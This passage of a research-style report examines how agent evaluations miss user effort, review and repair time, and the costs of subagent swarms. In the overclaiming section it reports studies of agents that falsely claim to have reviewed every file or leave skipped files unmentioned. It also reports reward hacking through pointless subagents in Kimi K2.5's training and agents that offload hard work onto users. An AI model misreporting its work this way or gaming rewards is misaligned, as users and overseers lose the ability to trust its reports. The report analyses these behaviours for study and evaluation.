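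Newer models do much better. GPT-5.5, which Trinh and colleagues added later, passed 29% of all tasks and had an Ask-F1 of 53%. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3, MuseSpark 1.3 scores 66.9 and Muse Wonder 1.0 scores 79.7, all well above both GPT-5.5's pass rate and its Ask-F1. The near-total failures in the table are therefore out of date, though the best models still miss some gaps.

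### Charging for the user's effort in training

An agent that asks too little could learn to ask by training with a user. But if training doesn't penalize the agent for the effort it asks of the user, the incentive model predicts that it will then ask for too much. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained agents with and without such a penalty in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*. They call their method PPP, for productivity, proactivity and personalization.

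The researchers cut the descriptions of software problems from an average of 194 words to 11. The agent, a model with 36 billion parameters, received the short version, while a user simulator had the full one. The agent's main task was to find the functions in the code that needed changes. Its second task was to search for answers to difficult research questions.

The simulator sorted the agent's questions by how much effort they would take the user. A question was low-effort if the full description contained the answer. It was medium-effort if the answer wasn't there and the user would think about it, then reply "I don't know". It was high-effort if the user would have to do extra work, such as reading documentation or exploring the code.

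The reward was the sum of a task score, an effort term and a term for following the user's preferences, such as a preference for multiple-choice questions. The effort term added 0.05 if all the questions were low-effort, and subtracted 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. Since a perfect task score was 1, a high-effort question generally increased the expected reward only if it raised the expected task score by more than half of the maximum. Sun and colleagues chose these amounts by testing which ones produced sensible questioning, so they don't correspond to anyone's time.

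Training also limited the total reward to between 0 and 1, so questions can't lower it below 0. Two high-effort questions cancel a perfect task score, but a third adds no further penalty, and an agent that fails the task completely loses no reward however many questions it asks.

To evaluate the trained agents, Sun and colleagues counted a session as low-effort only if every question was low-effort. They also counted a session as high-effort if the agent gave a wrong solution without asking anything, since the user would have to find and correct the mistake. The measure therefore includes some of the effort that wrong guesses cause users, as well as the effort of answering questions. The table gives the results for finding functions.

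| Terms in the training reward | Task score | Low-effort sessions |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.6 | 43.7% |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% |
| Task and effort | 55.5 | 87.2% |
| Task, effort and preferences | 56.3 | 75.6% |

The agent trained only on the task found functions as well as the one trained on all three terms, but its share of low-effort sessions was 33 points lower. An evaluator who looked only at results would have rated the two agents equally.

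Zhou and Sun (2025), in *The Quest of User-Effective AI Agents*, report that when they trained an agent without the effort term, medium-effort questions rose to 0.53 per session and high-effort ones to 0.31. They describe this agent as becoming almost "lazy", because it gave the user hard work that it could have done itself. With all three terms, medium-effort questions rose from 0.13 to 0.38 early in training and then fell to 0.04, while low-effort questions rose from 0.35 to 0.92. This agent first learned to ask more, and then to ask for things the user could easily provide.

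This is better evidence about users than the experiments with calculators and translators, because the helper, though simulated, was meant to answer questions as a user would. When training didn't penalize the agent for using the helper's effort, the agent learned to ask the helper for more work.

A preliminary test also shows that penalizing questions can discourage good ones. With neither penalties nor a bonus, an agent asked 4.65 questions, of which 2.39 were good. Penalties alone cut the total to 0.81 and the good ones to 0.72. Adding the bonus raised the number of good questions only to 1.02. Some of the good questions the agent dropped may have been unnecessary, since a question can be easy to answer and still make no difference to the result.

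The fully trained agent learned to tell when it lacked information. It asked a question in every software session with a vague description but in only 6% of those with a precise one. On a harder version of the task, where it had to repair the software and pass tests, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36% with vague descriptions but fell from 55.8% to about 53% with precise ones.

### Rewarding questions that help

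Trinh and colleagues also trained the model Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. Their reward gives 0.3 for a question that targets a blocker and subtracts 0.1 for one that is irrelevant or repeats a resolved blocker. At the end of the attempt, it adds the fraction of blockers the model found. The model's precision, recall and pass rate improved on tasks it hadn't seen. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, so the model seems to have learned something general about noticing gaps.

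This reward strongly encourages questions. If a task has four blockers, finding a new one adds 0.3 immediately and 0.25 at the end, while a miss subtracts 0.1. Asking therefore raises the expected reward whenever a question has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new blocker. That may suit a model that hardly ever asks, but a user who needs ten minutes for each answer would probably want the agent to be more selective.

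Another approach is to pay for a question according to how much its answer helps. In Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, the method is called CIGAsk, and it uses counterfactual credit, meaning credit based on a comparison with what would have happened without a contribution. For each question, a fixed copy of the model estimates the probability of the correct final answer with and without the user's reply. The credit is

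log P(correct answer | reply included) − log P(correct answer | reply removed).

For example, a user asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward amount" from a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. If the agent asks for "more context", the user repeats the request, which barely raises the probability of the right figure. Asking which period the user means earns much more credit, because the reply identifies a single figure.

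An agent that never asks can't learn to ask from this credit, so Li and colleagues add a second reward that depends on whether the request was ambiguous. The agent gains 0.3 for asking about an ambiguous request, and loses 0.3 if it fails to ask about an ambiguous request or asks about a clear one.

On questions about financial tables, the trained 7-billion-parameter model asked about 87.3% of ambiguous requests and 26.0% of clear ones. When trained without the second reward, it asked about only 17.1% of ambiguous requests. When trained without the counterfactual credit, it asked about 76.3%, but its answers after asking were less accurate. An untrained model given the option to ask did so for more of the clear requests (41.0%) than the ambiguous ones (32.9%).

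Even the trained model would interrupt many users unnecessarily. About 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous. Out of 100 requests, the model would ask about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, so about three-fifths of its questions would go to users whose requests were already clear. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long users take to answer, and the reward doesn't include that time.

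### Telling the agent what a question costs

The right amount of asking varies between users, so a single price built into training can't suit everyone. Berant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play*, put the price in the agent's instructions and trained it with many different prices. The reward is

R = accuracy − α × (number of questions) − β × (words in the answer),

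with accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. If a question would raise expected accuracy by more than α points, the agent should ask it. The charge for words matters because an agent can also avoid asking by answering every possible meaning of the request, which leaves the user more to read.

On general-knowledge questions, the trained model asked for clarification about 55% of the time when there was no penalty for asking, 43% when the penalty was 2 points and 18% when it was 20. It also adjusted sensibly to penalties that it hadn't seen in training. Averaged over all penalties, its reward on ambiguous questions was 6.6. The untrained model got 1.3 if it always answered directly and −9.6 if it always asked first.

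Without this training, telling a model the price of a question didn't reliably work. As the price rose, Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate of asking increased from 24% to 50%. Gemini 3 Flash's rate fell, as it should, from 34% to 22%. Both models are old, and newer ones may handle stated prices better.

This method is the closest of these to the value-of-information rule, since the price can differ for each user. But someone has to supply the price, and Berant and colleagues leave inferring it from users' behaviour to later work.

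### When only the user can carry out a step

In the phone-support tasks of τ²-Bench, the agent often must involve the customer, and each sees only part of the situation. Barres and colleagues generate these tasks by combining small faults and fixes, so a program can check whether the phone works at the end. They also tie the simulated customer to the phone's state, so the customer can report only what its own tools reveal.

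Comparing agents with and without a customer helps separate two kinds of failure. An agent that fails even when it controls every tool doesn't know how to fix the phone. If it succeeds alone but fails with a customer, it has trouble directing someone else. The lower success rates of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini with a customer reflect this second kind of failure. Sierra's *benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* explains that an agent working with a customer has to follow the company's policy, explain each step, wait for the result and revise its plan. A mistake in any of these can make the whole task fail.

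The benchmark's retail and airline tasks have a stricter check, which *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* describes as requiring the agent to leave the final database correct and give the customer all the essential information. Two successful agents can still demand very different amounts of work from the customer. Suppose there is a 20% chance that airplane mode is the cause of a fault and a 40% chance that a restart will fix it. Switching off airplane mode takes 0.2 minutes and restarting takes 3. If the agent starts with the restart, the customer spends an average of 3.12 minutes on the two steps. Starting with airplane mode lowers the average to 2.6 minutes, because the customer sometimes avoids the restart, but the agent's score is the same.

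The value-of-information rule can in principle handle this choice if an instruction replaces the question. But Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume the agent carries out all physical actions itself, and say their method isn't designed for shared control.

### When the user's effort is worth something

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Task Completion Agents are Not Ideal Collaborators* that agents shouldn't simply minimise the user's effort, which we have so far treated only as a drawback. People often don't know what they want until they have seen some results. They may also want to understand the work, not just have it done.

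One of their examples is a data scientist who asks an agent to analyse a survey, receives a finished report with hundreds of lines of code, and doesn't notice the wrong assumptions in it. Working through the analysis in smaller steps would have taken more effort but given a better result. Another is a student who gets step-by-step answers to a mathematics assignment, finishes quickly and then does badly in later tests. The assignment was meant to make the student put in the effort that the agent saved.

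Shen and colleagues therefore propose measuring collaborative effort scaling, which is how the value of the joint work grows as the user puts in more effort. They record the best result reached, the improvement after the first draft, and how much value is lost if the user gives up after too many rounds without progress. A good agent makes the user's additional effort worthwhile and keeps them from giving up too early.

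In a test on travel planning with simulated users, every model's plans stopped improving after about five rounds. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.617 working alone and 0.672 at the end of a collaboration. GPT-4o scored 0.518 alone but 0.479 with the user, so the user's effort made its plans worse. Each model did best when the ratio of agent effort to user effort was within a certain range, and results got worse when either side did too much of the work.

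The argument is convincing for tasks that are partly meant to help the user learn or form a judgement. It is consistent with the value-of-information rule, because the benefit of a question can include what the user gains by thinking about it. If the employee needs to understand the company's billing rules anyway, a 3-minute question might be worth asking even if the chance of error is only 3%. The argument does conflict with a training reward like PPP's, which penalizes every high-effort question.

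However, the experiment doesn't test the argument's claim about understanding. Shen and colleagues measured the quality of the travel plan and counted rounds of conversation, and simulated users don't learn anything that benefits them later. GPT-4o's result is also a reason not to assume that a user's effort is valuable in itself. If evaluators assumed this, an agent could hand an employee forty invoices to check and get credit for teaching the employee about billing. Evaluators need to record effort and benefit separately to distinguish effort that helps the user from effort that doesn't.

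### What simulated users can measure

A simulated user loses no real time when an agent asks it for help, so researchers must choose what to count as its effort. Trinh and colleagues count irrelevant questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, in their question-answering experiment, penalize messages longer than a set number of words. Shen and colleagues count rounds and, in a separate analysis, the tokens the user writes. All of these are easy to record, but none measures how long a person would take.

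PPP labels a question's effort by where the answer is found, not by how hard it would be for a person to produce. In one of Sun and colleagues' examples, the agent asks for the exact sequence of operations that triggers a confusing error. The simulated user replies with three precise programming steps, and the question counts as low-effort because those steps were in the full description. A real person who had written an 11-word request might have to reproduce the error to answer it.

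The labels also depend on which model plays the user. When Sun and colleagues tested the same trained agent with five user simulators, its task score varied only from 54.7 to 58.1, but its share of low-effort sessions ranged from 74.9% with GPT-4o to 89.5% with GPT-5. If two agents were tested with different simulators, a ten-point difference in their shares of low-effort sessions could therefore come from the simulators alone.

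Sun and colleagues also tested their agent with 33 people who had programming experience. The participants liked its questions, and in 79% of sessions they said the number of questions was about right. But the agent asked more high-effort questions than either GPT-5 or the model it was trained from, although it had asked almost none in training. The researchers think this is partly due to a gap between simulated and real effort.

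Its advantage over GPT-5 also disappeared. The trained agent averaged 62.0 in the simulated evaluations and GPT-5 averaged 40.4, but participants gave the trained agent an overall rating of 3.75 and GPT-5 3.79. These comparisons aren't like for like, because the participants were working on complete repairs, and GPT-5 resolved 85% of the problems while the trained agent resolved 71%. Still, the trained agent's better questions didn't lead participants to prefer it overall.

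Simulators are more useful for comparing agents under the same conditions. High-effort questions increased when Sun and colleagues removed the effort term, and this is hard to explain as a quirk of the simulator because both agents trained with the same one. The result is good evidence about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't measure how many minutes a real user would lose.

Someone has to time real people answering an agent's questions to estimate how long a question takes them. An error in that estimate can easily reverse the decision about whether to ask. Suppose a developer trains an agent to assume that a question takes an employee 3 minutes when it really takes 12. If a mistake would take 60 minutes to repair, the agent asks whenever its chance of error is above 5%, but it should ask only when the chance is above 20%. At a 10% chance of error, each question takes 12 minutes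 of the employee's time to avoid an expected loss of 6 minutes.

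## How much work remains for the user after a run is scored as a success?

A transcript records the questions an agent asks its user, but not the repairs the user makes after the episode ends. Suppose the billing agent asks for no help, its fix passes every test, and the episode scores 1. The next day, the employee finds that the agent pasted the same calculation into three files, wrote no new tests and left the documentation describing the old rule. Tidying this up takes 40 minutes, which the score omits and even a perfect log of the episode wouldn't show. If the tests are the only check, the agent also gains nothing by writing tidier code.

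### Code that passes its tests but isn't ready to use

METR's *Research Update* (August 2025) was an early attempt to measure these repairs. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The projects' developers had taken 1.3 hours per task on average and had written tests that the agent didn't see.

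The agent's code passed those tests 38% of the time, give or take 19 points. METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions and judged whether the projects could merge them (add them to the shared code) without substantial extra work. None was ready to merge, including the four that had passed the tests.

| Defect | Among 11 submissions that failed the tests | Among 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
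| Main function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or substandard documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems of code quality | 64% | 50% |

The researchers estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission ready, or 26 minutes if it had passed the tests. About a third of the original work remained after a run was scored as a success. These are rough estimates by people who hadn't written the original code, and the 26-minute figure comes from only four submissions. The projects also had stricter standards than most, and the model is long out of date.

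A larger follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), used better-qualified judges. Four maintainers, the people who decide what goes into a project, reviewed 296 submissions by AI agents without knowing who or what had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore treated 68% as a score of 100%, so a 34% acceptance rate counted as 50%.

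Even on this scale, acceptance rates were about 24 points lower than automatic test scores, and maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the submissions that passed the tests. Some had only stylistic faults, but others didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The agents had no chance to respond to comments, as a human developer usually would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, which generally means that models have seen its tasks or solutions in training.

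The gap persists in newer models. *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reports July results in which Claude Opus 5 solved 62.1% of tasks when only the software's behaviour counted, but 34.7% when code quality counted too. More than two-fifths of its working solutions therefore fell short on quality. The judges were a panel of two models, not maintainers, and the results don't include the repair time each solution needed.

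Some of these faults cause no trouble until much later. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which a project's warnings were all meant to go through one new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and wrote the other lines straight to the error output. The warning looks the same today, but if a developer later changes where the function sends its text, the two parts will end up in different places. Lu and colleagues work for Cognition, which sells a coding agent, but the maintainers who set the tasks decided what would block a merge.

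Maintainers can miss faults too. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined 30 merged changes that agents had written to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, while 9 made no significant difference or made things worse. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests that came with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change had worked.

Errors that nobody repairs can also accumulate. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes a stress test in which models repeatedly edited files with little human checking. After 20 rounds, strong models had degraded the content by roughly 19–34%, although Python code degraded by less than 1%. The test used a simple agent setup, and Microsoft notes that commercial systems can reduce the damage by checking their work as they go.

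### How review and repair reduce the time saved

Whether an agent saves time depends on how long people spend on its output and how long the task would have taken without it. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks from 44 occupations, combine these quantities in one formula. An expert gets a draft from a model and reviews it. If it isn't good enough, the expert does the whole task again from scratch. The expected time is

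E[T] = M + R + (1 − w)H,

where M is the model's working time, R is the expert's review time, H is the time the expert would need without the model, and w is the chance that the draft is good enough. They estimate w by how often experts prefer the model's work to a human professional's.

An expert working alone needed 404 minutes (H), and reviewing GPT-5's draft took 109 (R). GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes to produce a draft (M), which was good enough 39% of the time (w). If the expert does the task alone whenever the draft isn't good enough, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That is 1.12 times as fast as working without the model, whereas comparing only GPT-5's working time with the expert's gives a speedup of 90. With the expert's work at $361 and the review at $86, the task becomes 1.18 times cheaper, compared with 474 times if only the model's cost is counted.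 If the expert instead keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough, the speedup rises to 1.39.

The model saves time only if w is greater than (M + R)/H. With GPT-5's times, this threshold is about 28%. GPT-4o's w was only 12.5%, and using it made the expert slower.

When review takes nearly as long as the task, even a very reliable agent saves little. Suppose the employee could repair the billing software alone in 60 minutes. The agent takes 5 minutes and the employee needs 40 to review its work. If 90% of the agent's repairs are good enough, the expected time is

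5 + 40 + 0.1 × 60 = 51 minutes.

The agent saves only 9 minutes, and a perfect agent would save only 15. If 90% is the share of repairs that pass the tests, and the employee would accept half of those, w is 45%. The expected time is then 78 minutes, which is longer than the employee would take without the agent.

GDPval assumes that the expert must redo every rejected draft from scratch, which is probably too harsh. When other experts rated the GPT-5 drafts that had lost to a professional's work, their most common rating was "acceptable but subpar". *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) recalculates the speedup with the time needed to fix a failed draft ranging from zero to a full redo, and gets values from 1.12 to 3.56. The speedup can't exceed 3.56 even if every draft is perfect, because the expert still spends 109 minutes checking each one.

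The formula is also too generous because it assumes that the reviewer notices every fault, and it leaves out the damage a missed fault can do. Experts rated about 3% of GPT-5's losing drafts as catastrophic, for example because they gave a wrong diagnosis.

### When the agent's own report is unreliable

A reviewer could save time by relying on the agent's account of what it did, if that account were accurate. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* measures how often agents overclaim, which means describing work in the final report that the transcript shows they didn't do, such as reading a file they never opened. The result may still be correct, so an agent can overclaim in a run that scores as a success.

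The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files in five scenarios, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. They planted one to four defects in each set. A program then searched the output of the agents' tools for lines that occurred in only one file. If even one of these lines had reached the agent or one of its subagents, the whole file counted as covered. Another model compared the agent's report with the list of files the agent had not covered.

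Even by this lenient standard, agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of these incomplete runs the agent claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the missed files. When the researchers required six of the models to use subagents, more runs covered every file, but each model still failed to disclose the missed files in at least 83% of its incomplete runs.

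Agents that falsely claimed a full review failed to report 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had covered every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete failed to report 76.8%, but their users had a warning.

When an agent accurately reports what it skipped, the user knows what is left to check. Suppose an agent reviews 30 of 40 files, and the user needs 3 minutes to check each one. If the agent lists the ten files it skipped, the user can finish the review in 30 minutes. If it claims to have read all 40, the user can either trust it and leave ten files unread, or spend two hours checking everything.

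False claims also make true ones less useful, because the user can't tell them apart. In the experiment, 988 reports mentioned no gap, but only 37% of them followed a review that had covered every file, so a careful user would have had to check all 988.

Lijo works out what misplaced trust costs in a simple model of checking. Let q be the chance that a draft contains a defect, κ the average time needed to find one, R the time to repair it (not the review time in GDPval's formula), and c the time lost if it goes unnoticed. The reviewer's best checking time is

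κ ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − R),

and zero if q is below q†. Suppose κ is 5 minutes, R is 10, c is 600 and q is 20%. The reviewer should check for about 16 minutes, which leaves a 0.8% chance that a defect slips through. A reviewer who believes that q is only 2% checks for about 4 minutes, and the chance rises to 8.5%. This saves about 12 minutes of checking and repair now but adds about 46 minutes of expected trouble later.

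An experiment with an AI reviewer shows the same pattern. Errors appeared in 30% of the drafts. When Lijo told the reviewer that the figure was 3%, it let a wrong number through in 22.5% of drafts. When it had the true figure, it let none through. The reviewer's instructions stated the cost of checking and of errors, so the experiment doesn't show how much a person would check.

The researchers spread the evidence across large sets of files because simpler sets didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. But the problem persists in newer models. In November 2026 the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quoted OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting their work.

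### Does human work leave just as much to do?

People's work also needs review and repair, so some of this time may not be due to AI. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left out the time needed to review a professional's work. Suppose this review also took 109 minutes, including when the expert redid the work. The task would then take 513 minutes without GPT-5 and about 426 with it, and the speedup would rise modestly, from 1.12 to 1.20.

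The objection that people's work also needs repairs applies more strongly to raw acceptance rates. Maintainers in METR's follow-up turned down almost a third of the human changes that their projects had already merged, so not every rejection of an agent's work is evidence of a fault peculiar to agents. However, a score that treats a draft as finished still overstates what the agent did, even if a person's draft would need the same repairs. Whether agents leave more work than people do is a separate question.

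Evidence from software projects is mixed. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. But agents and people often work on different projects, which can reverse a comparison. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that projects merged 87.4% of changes by agents that didn't disclose their involvement and 78.9% of changes by people. Within the same project, after adjustments for size, tool and month, the agents' rate was 4 percentage points lower.

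These records are also a poor measure of how long people spend on review. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), about 59% of the agent-written changes that had any review had only other agents as recorded reviewers. A maintainer may also read a change without leaving a comment.

An early-2025 METR study avoided the problem of comparing different projects by randomly assigning whether 16 developers could use AI on each of their tasks. Lijo's reanalysis found that they spent 14.9 minutes per task on fixes after review when they could use AI, and 9.7 minutes when they couldn't. The data are compatible with anything from a slight saving to 12 extra minutes per task with AI. The study tested people working with AI tools, not agents that worked alone and then handed over the result.

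To settle the question, researchers would have to assign similar tasks at random to agents and to people, let both revise their work after comments, and hide from reviewers who did the work. They would add up the time other people spent on instructions, review and repair, including repairs in the months after delivery. Lijo also proposes a blind audit of the final work from both groups, since a group can look faster just by letting more errors through. If agents saved 18 minutes per task but left three more defects per hundred tasks, they would be worth using only if each extra defect took less than 18/0.03 = 600 minutes to deal with.

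Studies like this are becoming harder to run. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer models seem to speed developers up, but some developers declined to join its follow-up experiment or kept some of their work out of it. To prevent developers from leaving work out, researchers could draw tasks from a project's whole list of open work instead of letting developers choose them.

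## What happens when an agent can create subagents?

The employee spent 40 minutes tidying up after the billing agent. The agent could instead have created subagents to write the missing tests, merge the duplicated calculation and correct the documentation. That would have spared the employee the work, but the score may not count the subagents' effort.

Developers can train a model to make such handoffs. In the orchestration survey cited earlier, Zhang considers Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, the clearest public example. According to Kimi's launch post, the model can direct up to 100 subagents and make up to 1,500 tool calls in one task. Its successor, K2.6, raised those limits to 300 subagents and 4,000 steps.

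### How Kimi K2.5 learns to delegate

Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), calls the method Parallel-Agent Reinforcement Learning, or PARL. In each training attempt, the orchestrator receives a task and can either use a tool itself or create a group of subagents and give each one a subtask. The subagents work at the same time, each in its own context, and send back their results. The orchestrator reads these, starts another group if it needs one, and eventually gives an answer. Training then adjusts the orchestrator according to its reward.

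The subagents are frozen copies of earlier versions of the model, so training doesn't change them. Moonshot begins with small subagents to save computing power and later switches to larger ones.

The orchestrator treats a subagent's reply as an observation, much like a web page it has opened. Training reinforces or discourages the orchestrator's own decisions, but not what the subagent did to produce the reply.

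Moonshot gives two reasons for this design. The first is the problem of joint results described earlier. If one subagent's mistake made the billing repair fail, training would also discourage another subagent's correct search. The second is that training the orchestrator and subagents together tends to be unstable, because the orchestrator would be learning to direct subagents whose behaviour kept changing.

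Freezing the subagents avoids the problem of dividing credit among them but doesn't solve it. The orchestrator still loses reward when a subagent's mistake ruins the answer, so it can get more reward by checking replies and avoiding subtasks that subagents often get wrong.

### Why the orchestrator needs extra rewards

The PARL reward has three terms:

r = λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish + r_perf.

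The first term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, and r_finish rewards it according to the share of subagents that finish their subtasks. The last term, r_perf, measures how well the orchestrator completed the whole task. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much r_parallel and r_finish count.

Without r_parallel, the orchestrator may fall into serial collapse, in which it does everything itself and never learns to delegate. Suppose that early in training it succeeds 80% of the time alone but only 70% of the time with subagents, because it divides tasks badly. A reward for results alone would discourage delegation before the orchestrator had practised it enough to improve. If success earns 1 and r_parallel adds 0.2 for creating subagents, delegating earns 0.9 on average and working alone earns 0.8, so the orchestrator keeps delegating.

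That bonus lets the orchestrator earn 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 by giving many subagents pointless assignments and doing the real work itself. Moonshot calls this spurious parallelism and treats it as reward hacking, which means raising the reward without doing what the designers wanted. The r_finish term makes this kind of hacking harder, because subagents with impossible or meaningless assignments often don't finish. If finishing every subtask adds another 0.2, genuine delegation earns 1.1.

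However, a subagent can finish a useless task. An orchestrator that asked twenty subagents to count the lines in the same file could earn both bonuses in full. Moonshot therefore reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero over training, so the final stage rewards only the result. By then the orchestrator has practiced delegating, and it should keep doing so where it helps.

Pointless subagents no longer raise the reward at that stage, but they don't necessarily lower it either. In the translation experiment described earlier, a model kept using a free translator even where it made no difference to the score. An orchestrator could keep creating unnecessary subagents for the same reason, unless something else in training discourages it.

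### Critical steps measure delay

Moonshot also limits how long an attempt can take, using a measure called critical steps. It divides an attempt into stages. In each stage the orchestrator acts and may start a group of subagents, and the stage lasts until the slowest of them finishes. The total is

critical steps = Σₜ (S_main,ₜ + maxᵢ S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ),

where S_main,ₜ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage t, usually one, and S_sub,ᵢ,ₜ is the number taken by subagent i. Only the longest-running subagent in each stage counts.

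Suppose an agent working alone needs 60 steps. A swarm (an orchestrator with its subagents) uses 20 subagents that run in parallel and take 25 steps each. The orchestrator takes one step to start them and another to combine their results, so the swarm takes 1 + 25 + 1 = 27 critical steps, but 20 × 25 + 2 = 502 steps in all.

| Arrangement | Critical steps | Total steps |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 60 | 60 |
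| 20 subagents taking 25 steps each | 27 | 502 |
| One subagent taking 25 steps and 19 taking 5 each | 27 | 122 |

The measure is a good guide to how long the user waits if steps take similar amounts of time and the provider can run all the subagents at once. It is the same for the two swarms in the table, although one does four times as much work as the other.

This gives the orchestrator a strong reason to delegate. If the limit is 30 critical steps, the agent working alone runs out of steps and fails, while either swarm can finish. Moonshot creates this incentive intentionally, by training the model on wide searches and other tasks that are hard to complete one step at a time within the limits, without prompting it to use subagents.

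Moonshot argues that, under this measure, creating too many subtasks brings little benefit unless it shortens the longest branch. That is true for reducing delay, but the extra subagents also don't count against the limit. A twenty-first subagent that takes 25 steps adds 25 steps of work and no critical steps. If it makes success even slightly more likely, creating it raises the expected reward. By the definition used here, the orchestrator offloads work to every subagent except the slowest in each stage.

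Other developers lower an agent's reward when this work uses too many resources. *Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (Yuan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes an orchestrator called ParaManager, whose reward includes an efficiency term as well as a bonus for making several calls at once. The efficiency term has one part for the length of the attempt in tokens and another for the cost of the agents and tools the orchestrator calls. Each part gives full credit up to a target, then falls steadily to zero at twice the target. If the target is 10 units of tool cost, a run that uses 15 gets half the credit for cost and a run that uses 20 gets none.

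The two incentives can cancel out. Making enough parallel calls adds 0.5 to ParaManager's reward, and reaching twice the target cost subtracts 0.5. Beyond that point, additional calls don't reduce the reward further, so the penalty discourages them only within a limited range.

### What the swarm scores show

Moonshot tested K2.5 with and without subagents on three sets of tasks. BrowseComp consists of questions that take a lot of web research to answer. WideSearch tasks require collecting many facts, and the score reflects how many are correct and how many are missing. Moonshot's in-house benchmark includes downloading many files, reading more than 100 documents and writing very long texts.

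| Benchmark | One agent | Swarm | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 78.4 | 17.8 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | 79.0 | 6.3 |
| In-house benchmark | 41.6 | 58.3 | 16.7 |

Moonshot didn't match the two arrangements for total compute. It compared their scores, running times and critical steps, none of which measures all of the subagents' work. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each subagent up to 100, so ten subagents could take up to 1,000 steps in total. The gains show what K2.5 can do with subagents, but they may come partly from doing more work.

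Much of the BrowseComp gain seems to come from letting the model continue after its context fills up. The single agent that scored 60.6 automatically failed any task that outgrew its context of 256,000 tokens. When Moonshot let a single agent discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9, which closes 14.3 points of the 17.8-point gap. Chance may explain some of the remaining 3.5 points, because the scores come from single runs of the benchmark.

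The time savings are clearer. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times as fast as the single agent. The advantage grew with the target score, because the single agent needed about four times as long to reach 70% as to reach 30%, while the swarm's time stayed fairly low throughout.

### How many tokens a swarm uses

Because a subagent's work doesn't appear in the orchestrator's transcript, *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (2026) separates two token counts. The orchestration token cost covers the visible requests and replies, and the agentic token cost covers what happens inside the agent that receives the request. The total for a call is their sum. If the billing agent sends a 200-token request to a subagent, which uses 40,000 tokens to find the answer and returns a 300-token reply, the orchestration token cost is 500 tokens and the total is 40,500.

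A physics project from October 2026 shows how large the total can become. In *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026), AI agents searched for ways to strengthen an unusual state of matter. Token use rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents:

| Arrangement | Tokens used, in millions |
|---|---|
| Two agents working separately, in total | 70–143 |
| Swarm of 5 | 173–271 |
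| Swarm of 18 | 423–458 |
| Swarm of 48 | 936–979 |

These figures count each message once. An agent usually rereads earlier messages as it works, so the models probably processed many more tokens.

Some of the extra work in a swarm is duplication. *SquidAgent* (2026) points out that subagents may have to rediscover things the orchestrator already knows. Suppose the billing repair has four parts that take 10 minutes each. One agent finishes in 40 minutes. Four subagents that each spend 3 minutes rereading the code finish in 13 minutes, but do 52 minutes of work in total. *SquidAgent*'s rule is to work in parallel only when this takes less time than doing the parts in sequence, including coordination overhead. A rule based on delay alone would choose the subagents here because it ignores the 12 extra minutes of work.

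### More subagents don't reliably save more time

Adding subagents also doesn't always speed up the work. *SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 problems, including web searches, mathematics and finding the cause of software failures. The orchestrator couldn't use tools or answer by itself, so it had to delegate. All ten models chose their subagents from the same six smaller models.

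The researchers measured two aspects of parallel work. The parallelism rate is the average number of subagents running at once, counting only periods when at least one is running. The parallelism gain is

(time spent in model calls + time spent in tool calls) / time elapsed.

A gain of 1 means the calls ran one after another, and a gain of 3 means three hours of calls ran in one hour.

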